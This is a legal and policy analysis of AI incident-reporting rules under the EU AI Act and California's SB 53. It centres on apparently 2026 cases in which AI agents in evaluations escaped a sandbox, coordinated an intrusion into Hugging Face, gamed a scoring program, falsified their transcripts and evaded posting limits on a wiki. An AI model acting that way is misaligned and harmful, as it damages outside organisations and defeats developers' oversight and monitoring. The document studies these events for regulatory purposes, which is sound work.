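Article 73 and most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. It did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their original dates, so Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

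In practice, Article 73 may have nothing to apply to, because the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. This covers every system on sale today, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a recruitment tool sold in 2026 rejects thousands of women, its provider can argue that it owes no report under Article 73, and could argue the same in 2029 if the design had not changed significantly. This consequence for incident reports follows from the text, although the Omnibus does not spell it out and an authority might resist it.

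The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 73. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. If the laboratory robot counts as machinery, its manufacturer would report the technician's broken arm under those rules. Cars and aircraft were already outside Article 73.

Once the duty applies, failing to report could cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

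### The duty on makers of general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not delay Article 55(1)(c), which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their providers must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the Commission. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office gained enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). In September 2026, the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

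Article 55(1)(c) uses the term "serious incident", but the European Commission acknowledges that Article 3(49) defines it only for AI systems. A model is the trained component, while a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot with an interface and access to files. One model can be inside thousands of systems that other companies sell.

If a chatbot built on another company's model talks a user into a dangerous fast and she ends up in hospital, that is a serious incident involving the chatbot, but it is less clear whether the model's developer has to report it. The law could be read widely, to cover every serious incident to which the model contributed, including those in products the developer cannot monitor, or narrowly, to cover only those that arose from a fault in the model itself. The wide reading fits the words "keep track of", which suggest that developers should look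 for incidents beyond their own products. The narrow reading is easier to comply with, but developers and their customers would often disagree about whose fault an incident was.

Conversely, an event can affect a model without harming anyone. If thieves copy the model's weights, nobody is injured and the developer can still use the original, so the theft would probably not count as serious harm to property under the Commission's test for high-risk systems.

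The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with this case directly. The code is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for a company to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. Commitment 9 of its chapter on safety and security covers serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
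| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |

For incidents involving deaths or infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It may report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

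The five-day category has no equivalent in Article 3(49). Under it, a signatory would have five days to report the theft in the previous section's example, where stolen weights are offered for sale. The three US state laws would not require a report until someone is hurt. A developer that has not signed could argue that the Act itself does not require one either, because the theft has not yet led to any of the four harms.

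The Commission has also published a reporting template for these developers, in November 2025 according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. act legal criticises the template for lacking a clear field that shows whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This is a small fault, but an official who receives several reports about one incident over several months needs to know the stage of each.

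### Models used only inside the company

California's law applies to a frontier developer once it starts to train a model, whereas the EU's rules depend more on whether the model is placed on the market. Article 2(1)(a), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market. The difference suggests that a model the developer uses only internally is outside Article 55(1)(c). Article 2(6) also exempts AI made solely for scientific research and development, and a developer might rely on this for an experimental model.

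There are two good arguments on the other side. First, a developer might use an unreleased model to run a service it sells to European customers, and it would be odd if the law ignored the model because customers receive only its output. Second, the unreleased model might be a later version of one already on the market. The developer could then be subject to Article 55(1)(c) for the released version, and the dispute would be about whether the two versions are the same model. Neither argument helps much if a wholly new model causes harm before its release.

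This gap could matter a great deal because developers use and test their strongest models internally before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

### From a misread scan to a deadline

Suppose a company starts selling a diagnostic system in September 2028, after the postponed rules for medical devices have begun to apply. On 2 October, the system labels a tumour as harmless. A doctor relies on the result and sends the patient home. On 20 October, the patient collapses and needs emergency surgery. Three days later, the hospital finds the misread scan and tells the company.

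The misclassification is an incident, and the surgery and hospital stay are serious harm to health. The doctor's decision makes the causation indirect, but indirect causation still counts. The European Commission's first example of an indirect cause is a doctor who relies on a wrong image analysis. Under the general rule, the company would have to report as soon as it established that the misclassification had probably caused the harm, and no later than 7 November, 15 days after it became aware of the incident. It could send an incomplete report first. It would have to tell the authority before altering the system in a way that might affect a later investigation of the causes.

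But the general rule does not apply here, because the system is a medical device. Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, providers of medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights, and the EU's separate laws on medical devices govern reports of injuries. Most systems that read medical scans are likely to be medical devices, so the Commission's example would rarely lead to a report under Article 73.

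The company might have to report something else. Suppose it investigates further and discovers on 10 November that the system misses tumours much more often in women than in men, in hospitals all over Germany. This could be large-scale discrimination. If it affects people in several member states, it could also be a "widespread infringement", which the company would have to report within two days.

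| Facts | Report under Article 73? | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The patient needs surgery | No | None |
| The patient needs surgery, and the system is not a medical device | Yes | 7 November |
| The patient dies, and the system is not a medical device | Yes | 2 November |
| The company discovers large-scale discrimination in one country | Yes | 25 November |
| The discrimination is a widespread infringement | Yes | 12 November |

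The diagnostic system might also be built on another developer's general-purpose model with systemic risk. The exception for medical devices limits reports about high-risk systems under Article 73, but it does not mention the duty in Article 55(1)(c). On the wide reading of that duty, the model's developer would have to tell the AI Office about the patient's injury, even though the provider of the diagnostic system would not have to report it under the AI Act. A developer that had signed the Code of Practice would have to report within 15 days. However, the developer might never hear about the injury, because the Act requires the hospital to inform the system's provider, not the model's developer.

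## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents judged against the definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do this, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. California's authorities decided that the state's law on dangerous behaviour by frontier models did not cover the incident, although one would expect such a law to. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers it.

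### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the open internet.

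*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

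OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet. Many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake and started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

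Greenblatt (2026) adds in a shorter summary with the same title that an unreleased internal model was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model named in the summary, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

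### Three categories that require harm

Within weeks of the break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied California's definition to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that three of the four categories of critical safety incident did not apply, because each requires actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same conclusion would hold under their laws once they take effect in January 2027.

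The most surprising result is that the break-ins fall outside the loss-of-control category. The agents escaped, so the event fits even the narrow meaning of the term, which excludes ordinary malfunctions. But the category requires a bodily injury, and nobody suffered one. Under the bill's July 2025 text, financial or property damage would have been enough. Hugging Face must have spent money investigating and repairing the breach, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it if legislators had kept that wording.

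The break-ins don't fit the category for access to model weights either, again because no one was injured. Hugging Face stores the weights of many models, but the category wouldn't apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights.

There is a slightly stronger case for placing the break-in in the category for catastrophic harm. Arnold and Llerena read that category as requiring casualties or damage above the law's threshold, and the break-in fell far below it. On the wider reading, a smaller harm could count if it resulted from a catastrophic risk. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. But someone would also have to show that the attack could foreseeably have caused harm above the threshold. The METR investigation could not settle this, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to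 leave out the extent of the security compromise.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

That leaves deception, which requires no harm but has four conditions.

One requirement is that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it possible but uncertain that the agents had done so. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But they might only have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

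Wijk and colleagues reported in August that agents did extensive research on how to falsify, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified output. The falsifications were small, and Greenblatt describes all the ones the investigators saw as tests that were easy to notice.

Greenblatt also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their target was the scoring program. OpenAI could argue, though not very convincingly, that tricking a program is not deception "against the frontier developer". OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, so a false score would have misled it.

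The next condition, that the deception served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, is harder to satisfy, because a scoring program measures performance and does not restrain or supervise anyone. But a company that wants to know what its agents have been doing will read the same transcripts the agents were falsifying, so false entries undermine its monitoring whatever the motive. A court could treat undermining the monitoring as a means to the agents' end, as when a burglar cuts an alarm wire. The agents also expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Part of the deception was therefore aimed at a control that apparently did not exist, and SB 53 does not address whether this counts.

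The agents defeated one of OpenAI's controls by escaping from the sandbox. However, they escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously a deceptive technique.

SB 53 also excludes deception in the context of an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED goes too far in reading the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test aimed to elicit hacking skills on specific tasks in a controlled environment and that, as far as they knew, it was not designed with an attack on a real company in mind. The August findings support them. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, so it is very unlikely to have designed the test to find out whether hundreds of them would cheat together. This condition is probably the easiest of the four to meet.

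Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the most difficult. It requires that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and a breach with limited financial losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

The later evidence also strengthens the case here. The agents organised themselves over several days and reached milestones that, according to Wijk and colleagues, none of them could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". The event probably raised experts' estimates of the risk, but whether that meets the definition depends on the baseline, which the law does not specify.

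OpenAI could also rely on the law's wording, which counts a model's deception of its developer only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. The best evidence of deception is a set of small falsified entries, which do not demonstrate much on their own. A regulator would have to argue that they were part of the same campaign as the coordinated attack on another company, which is the best evidence of danger.

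By the end of August, there was a respectable argument that OpenAI owed California a report, but it held only if all four conditions were met. If each had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24%.

The evidence also came late. If the 15-day period started by 21 July, when OpenAI announced that it was responsible, it ended by 5 August, three weeks before METR published its findings. OpenAI had the transcripts all along, but reviewing them took time. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer can't decide whether this definition applies without the information that incident reports are supposed to produce.

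### The answer from California's Office of Emergency Services

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office explained to the outlet that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

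That is a fair description of the law. If criminals steal an AI developer's payroll records, the state learns nothing from the theft about the risks of frontier models. But at Hugging Face the attacker was the developer's own model, so the comparison with ordinary cybersecurity incidents does not help much. The reason also does not identify which condition of the deception category the event did not meet. Snow's statement came 16 days before METR's report, so it cannot have taken into account the report's evidence of falsified transcripts.

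The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his earlier bill that was vetoed, would have covered the incident.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the break-in. California did not require this, so OpenAI could choose what to disclose and when.

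### Was it a serious incident in the EU?

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the break-in was reportable under the EU AI Act. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model or system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

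Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the Act does not apply to such incidents, but that a Commission official said it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption works when a model escapes and affects real systems.

The wording doesn't fit either side's interpretation well. Nobody planned the attack as a trial under real-world conditions, so that exception fits awkwardly. But it is also odd to call an intrusion into another company's servers "testing" just because it started in a test. The official's interpretation makes more sense of the exemption, which presumably exists because a contained experiment harms no one outside. A court that read the text strictly could still side with OpenAI.

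OpenAI's position would be stronger if all the models had been unreleased. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. Greenblatt estimates, however, that this model was responsible for only about one-twentieth of the activity. If the next agents to escape run only on an unreleased model, this argument will not apply, and the AI Office might have no right to a report. This is one way Bastians and Herbosch's warning about future incidents could come true.

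Even if the Act applies, the break-in has to have led to one of the four harms in its definition of a serious incident:

| Type of harm | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | No reported injuries |
| Critical infrastructure | Doubtful that a platform for sharing models qualifies, and no sign that the disruption was irreversible |
| Fundamental rights | Possible if the agents obtained personal data, but the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems would require an infringement on a large scale |
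| Property or the environment | Hugging Face had costs, but no known damage left its systems permanently unusable |

None of these fits well. The OECD's definition is easier to meet because it doesn't require a disruption of critical infrastructure to be irreversible. The OECD's automated monitor labelled the event an incident because the agents had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

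The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives a firmer basis for a report because its category for serious cybersecurity breaches does not require any of the four harms. That category may not cover a breach of somebody else's computers, but OpenAI was breached too, since the agents moved from machine to machine inside its own research network before they reached the internet.

### What the companies told the AI Office

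Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, but would not give details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally" before making them public, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI must therefore have contacted the Commission by 21 July, and Anthropic by 30 July.

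It is less certain how formal these contacts were. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats OpenAI's notification as the kind of report to the AI Office that the Act requires. For Anthropic, the word "bilaterally" suggests a private briefing, and one of the officials said that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". In November, journalists asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, whether the two companies had reported such incidents to the AI Office, and she said yes. She may have meant reports that Anthropic filed after July.

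A formal report does not prove that OpenAI thought it was obliged to file one. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had good reason to be cautious in July because the Commission would gain the power to enforce these rules on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

### RubyGems and the German website

Two incidents from May 2026 became public only in September. In both, OpenAI's agents used other people's websites in ways the owners had not permitted or that researchers considered hostile.

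On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report.

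It is not clear that OpenAI had to file a report. Euractiv's headline implies that it broke the rules, but the article acknowledges that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported. An attempt to exploit a flaw is a near miss unless it succeeds and does damage, and the Act's definition excludes near misses. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches also seems to require an actual breach. There was nothing to report on the facts OpenAI accepts, but there may have been if the researchers' account is right, depending on what the agents achieved. OpenAI holds most of the disputed evidence, and it also decided whether to file.

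The other incident involved German software developers' wiki, a website that its users edit together. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, the agents were allowed to read the site but not to post. They got around the restriction and left about 18,000 messages, apparently to gather tips about the program they were running under.

News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI reported this. A Reuters story of 7 September, carried by CNA as *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, says Regnier confirmed that it had. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German incident. Both outlets refer to Regnier's remark that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so they may have understood the same briefing differently. Reuters' account seems somewhat more likely,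 since it specifies what the report was about and The Brussels Times, using the Belga news agency, also says Regnier confirmed a report when asked about the wiki.

If OpenAI did file, it may have done more than the Act required. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, checks the incident against the definition and finds no death, no disrupted infrastructure, no known infringement of rights and nothing close to serious harm to property. It is hard to see why the wiki would merit a report and RubyGems would not, unless OpenAI believed that nothing improper had happened at RubyGems. The Commission did not disclose when it received the report on the wiki. That date determines whether OpenAI acted "without undue delay", as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. If a report was required and OpenAI waited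 until the press had the story, the report was probably late.

### Anthropic's break-ins

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

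These cases fit California's definition less well than the one at Hugging Face. Again, no injuries were reported, and a human mistake had already given the models internet access, so they did not have to defeat the control meant to block it. It is debatable whether Anthropic lost control of the models or just set up the test badly. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The EU's exemption for testing raises the same difficulty as before. But the organisations that were broken into would not have cared whether a model had escaped or someone had mistakenly given it internet access. Unlike California's deception category, a rule based on harm to outsiders would treat these cases and the Hugging Face one alike.

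### The Commission's questions

In October 2026, the AI Office asked both companies for information. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the request on 9 October, and Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, explains that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary statements insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers were disputing the Act's scope as the inquiry began.

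The first requests concerned general safety practices, such as using outside experts to test models and monitoring models after release. On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions about the incidents themselves. Three days later, Virkkunen said that the companies had been filing reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Changing the definition of a reportable incident would not solve this problem, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

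According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The Commission had to ask for the number, which suggests that the reports it had received were not a reliable count.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The same unnamed sources said that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. The duty to assess risks applies whether or not a serious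 incident has occurred, so the Commission could find that OpenAI had broken the law without deciding whether the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable.

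## Why reporting thresholds are vague and how they can be repaired

The argument over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in was partly about what words meant. A definition can also fail even when its wording is clear, and the fixes being discussed in California address some failures better than others.

### Four faults

The most visible fault in reporting thresholds is undefined words. The EU's AI Act does not specify how bad harm must be to count as "serious", and SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". Two lawyers who agree on every fact of an event may still disagree about whether it is reportable, and further investigation won't settle their disagreement.

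A definition may also require several conditions to hold at once. Arnold and Llerena criticise SB 53's deception category for this. If a model deceives its developer for a month and disables its own monitoring, the developer does not have to report it unless someone can also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Some conditions are clear, but a company can check them only after an investigation. If a reporting rule applies at $1 billion in damage, a developer whose model has attacked a chain of hospitals may need months to find out whether the damage came to $600 million or $1.2 billion.

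The company that would have to report an event also decides whether it qualifies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Clear wording limits a company's discretion but doesn't remove it, because the company also decides how hard to look for reportable events.

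Perfect definitions and a perfect investigation would resolve the vagueness that comes from undefined words and missing facts. They would not help with an event that clearly meets three of four conditions, or with a company that would rather not know.

Legislators have reasons to write vaguely. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous AI behaviour, and that SB 53's reports are meant to help policymakers refine the rules. Vague words also let people who disagree vote for the same text. Legislators added the condition about materially increased risk while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and it left both sides free to argue about its meaning later.

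Vague wording makes evasion easier, but precise wording does not rule it out, as two cases in Wei and Heim show. When US road safety rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One of them later issued a voluntary recall for the problems the regulator had identified. Some state data breach laws clearly exempted encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

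### Facts that only a report would bring out

Whether the Hugging Face attack demonstrated an increased risk depends on facts such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how their safeguards differed from those of models on sale. OpenAI had this information or could get it, but the state didn't have it. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting duty exists to produce such information, so it makes little sense for the duty to begin only once someone already has it.

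This argument is most persuasive for conditions about risk in general, because no single company has all the evidence. An odd trick by one developer's model may mean little until three other developers report it too. The argument matters less for injuries, which are usually obvious. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page states a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A condition that depends on each company's own estimate of catastrophic risk is neither standardised nor objective.

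However, a broad duty could overwhelm a small agency with reports, especially if companies file defensively. SB 53 penalizes failing to report but not overreporting. If a report costs $10,000 in staff and lawyers' time and the penalty is $1 million, a company that cares only about money should file whenever it sees more than a 1% chance of being penalized for not filing, and most of the resulting reports would be worthless.

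But that 1% is the combined chance that the event qualifies, the state finds out, and the state wins in court. If the state would catch only one unreported incident in twenty, the company should file only when it thinks the event is more than 20% likely to qualify. Filing can also lead to an investigation and bad press. If these raise the cost of a report above $50,000, not reporting is cheaper even when the event certainly qualifies. Defensive filing is therefore a problem mainly where enforcement is good. SB 53's enforcement is weak, so for now underreporting is probably the bigger risk in California.

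Two other drawbacks of broad duties are harder to dismiss. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect incident documents to be used in later lawsuits, so a badly designed duty could reduce the information that exists. Duties also accumulate, as in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have a total of at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. But Wei and Heim also cite a study in which mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

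### What it costs to read more reports

To illustrate the trade-off between narrow and broad reporting rules, suppose developers notice frontier models behaving oddly 1,000 times a year, and 20 of these events matter for public safety. A narrow rule would produce 5 reports, 4 of which matter. A broad rule would produce 198 reports, 18 of which matter. An official would need 6 hours to review each report.

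The narrow rule takes 5 × 6 = 30 hours of staff time a year, and the broad rule takes 198 × 6 = 1,188 hours. The broad rule takes 1,158 more hours and brings in 14 more important reports, or about 83 hours for each.

Now suppose an official first spends half an hour on each of the 198 reports to decide whether it deserves a full review, which takes 99 hours. If the official picks out exactly the 18 that matter, the full reviews take another 108 hours, for a total of 207.

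| | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Broad rule with first sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 5 | 198 | 198 |
| Important events reported, out of 20 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Staff hours a year | 30 | 1,188 | 207 |
| Additional hours per additional important report | – | 83 | 13 |

Officials will sort some reports wrongly. If they send 36 worthless reports to full review and set aside 2 important ones, the total rises to 411 hours, and finding each additional important report takes about 32 hours. That is still far less time than reviewing every report in full. Sorting saves time unless it sends at least 182 of the 198 reports to full review. The 2 important reports set aside also remain on file, where an official may notice them again when a similar event occurs, whereas the agency has nothing to go back to if nobody reported the earlier event.

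The example also suggests that a small agency could handle the broad rule at this volume. Even without sorting, the work would take one full-time official about two-thirds of a year. At $100 an hour, each additional important report costs about $8,300, which is very little if even one of them helps to prevent a disaster. The workload becomes a serious worry at higher volumes. With a hundred times as many events, the agency would need about 66 officials without sorting and about 12 with perfect sorting.

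Sorting doesn't reduce the companies' work, because they still have to write 198 reports. If a full report takes 20 hours, they spend 3,960 hours in total. If they can first send a one-hour notice for each event and write full reports only for the 18 events that the agency selects, they spend 558 hours.

### How aviation, medicine and nuclear power word their thresholds

Older industries have had decades to word their reporting thresholds so that people can apply them within hours or days. The quotations below come from US federal regulations as of 2025.

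An aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Serious injuries include almost any broken bone and any injury that "requires hospitalization for more than 48 hours", if the stay begins within seven days of the injury. An operator can apply this definition without a lawyer. The technician's broken arm in the laboratory robot example would qualify once an X-ray confirmed the break. The operator must also notify the board of certain listed events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt.

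Makers of medical devices must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they have information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm "if the malfunction were to recur". A manufacturer must therefore report even if it has no proof that its device caused the harm, or if a nurse noticed the fault before it hurt anyone.

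Operators of nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of an event that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of certain systems, such as those that shut down the reactor. They generally have eight hours to phone the commission and 60 days to send a written report.

| Industry | Reportable without an injury | Time allowed | Approximate volume |
|---|---|---|---|
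| Aviation, mandatory | Listed failures and substantial damage to the aircraft | Immediately | Over 1,000 civil accidents a year |
| Aviation, voluntary | Any safety concern | No deadline | 40,000 reports a year on average since 1975 |
| Medical devices | Malfunctions likely to cause serious harm if they recur | Usually 30 days | Over 2 million reports a year |
| Nuclear power | Events that could have disabled a safety function | Usually 8 hours, then 60 days | A few hundred written reports a year |

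The average for voluntary aviation reports is calculated from Wei and Heim's total of two million for NASA's scheme. They also cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers, which submit them because the law requires it. Without this requirement, the FDA would receive far fewer reports from the companies that know the devices best.

All three industries require some reports before anyone is hurt, so a threshold that does not depend on injury has precedent. The number of reports differs mainly because there are thousands of device makers and millions of devices, but fewer than 100 US power reactors. SB 53 applies to a small number of developers, so its report volume might be closer to that of nuclear power. A rule that covered every chatbot built on their models would produce a volume closer to that of medical devices.

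The nuclear wording is the hardest to copy. Engineers know in advance which systems have to work for a reactor to shut down safely, but there is no agreed list of a frontier model's safety functions. Legislators could instead require a report when a safeguard described in a developer's published safety framework fails. But a developer could then reduce its reporting duties by describing fewer safeguards.

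### The repairs and their costs

Numerical limits work well when a company can check them quickly. The 48-hour hospital stay is a good limit because the operator knows within two days whether it has been met. The $1 billion limit in California's SB 53 works poorly because companies learn late whether damage has reached it, and very few events do. That is 40,000 times the limit in aviation, where damage of more than $25,000 to someone else's property requires immediate notification. However, a low limit brings in trivial events. With any numerical limit, nearly identical events can also fall on opposite sides, and companies may argue that one large loss was two smaller ones.

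Lists of examples help people who have no time for legal analysis. They are easy to write but go out of date, and companies may treat unlisted events as exempt. Regulators can also publish them late, as the European Commission did with its examples for Article 73. Wei and Heim conclude that it is unclear whether AI laws should use lists, outcomes, types of system behaviour or breaches of procedure. A law can combine these approaches, as the aviation rules do.

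Including near misses adds the most new information and the most paperwork. One estimate that Wei and Heim cite puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. An agency that receives 5 reports of harm a year might then receive 1,500 reports of near misses, and spending even half an hour on each would take 750 hours. The FDA's test offers a usable way to decide what counts as a near miss, based on whether harm would be likely if the event happened again. Wei and Heim report a consensus that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. This protection reduces public accountability, but probably not by much, since most of these events would otherwise stay secret.

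A short notice followed by a full report works best when the facts take time to establish. Wei and Heim consider this suitable for severe AI incidents because the first notice lets officials decide whether they need to act while the company investigates. Arnold and Llerena would use it where a full report would distract engineers who are still trying to contain the problem. However, the first notice gives the agency very little information, and someone must make sure the full report arrives. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but does not require it to, so the state could wait indefinitely for an explanation.

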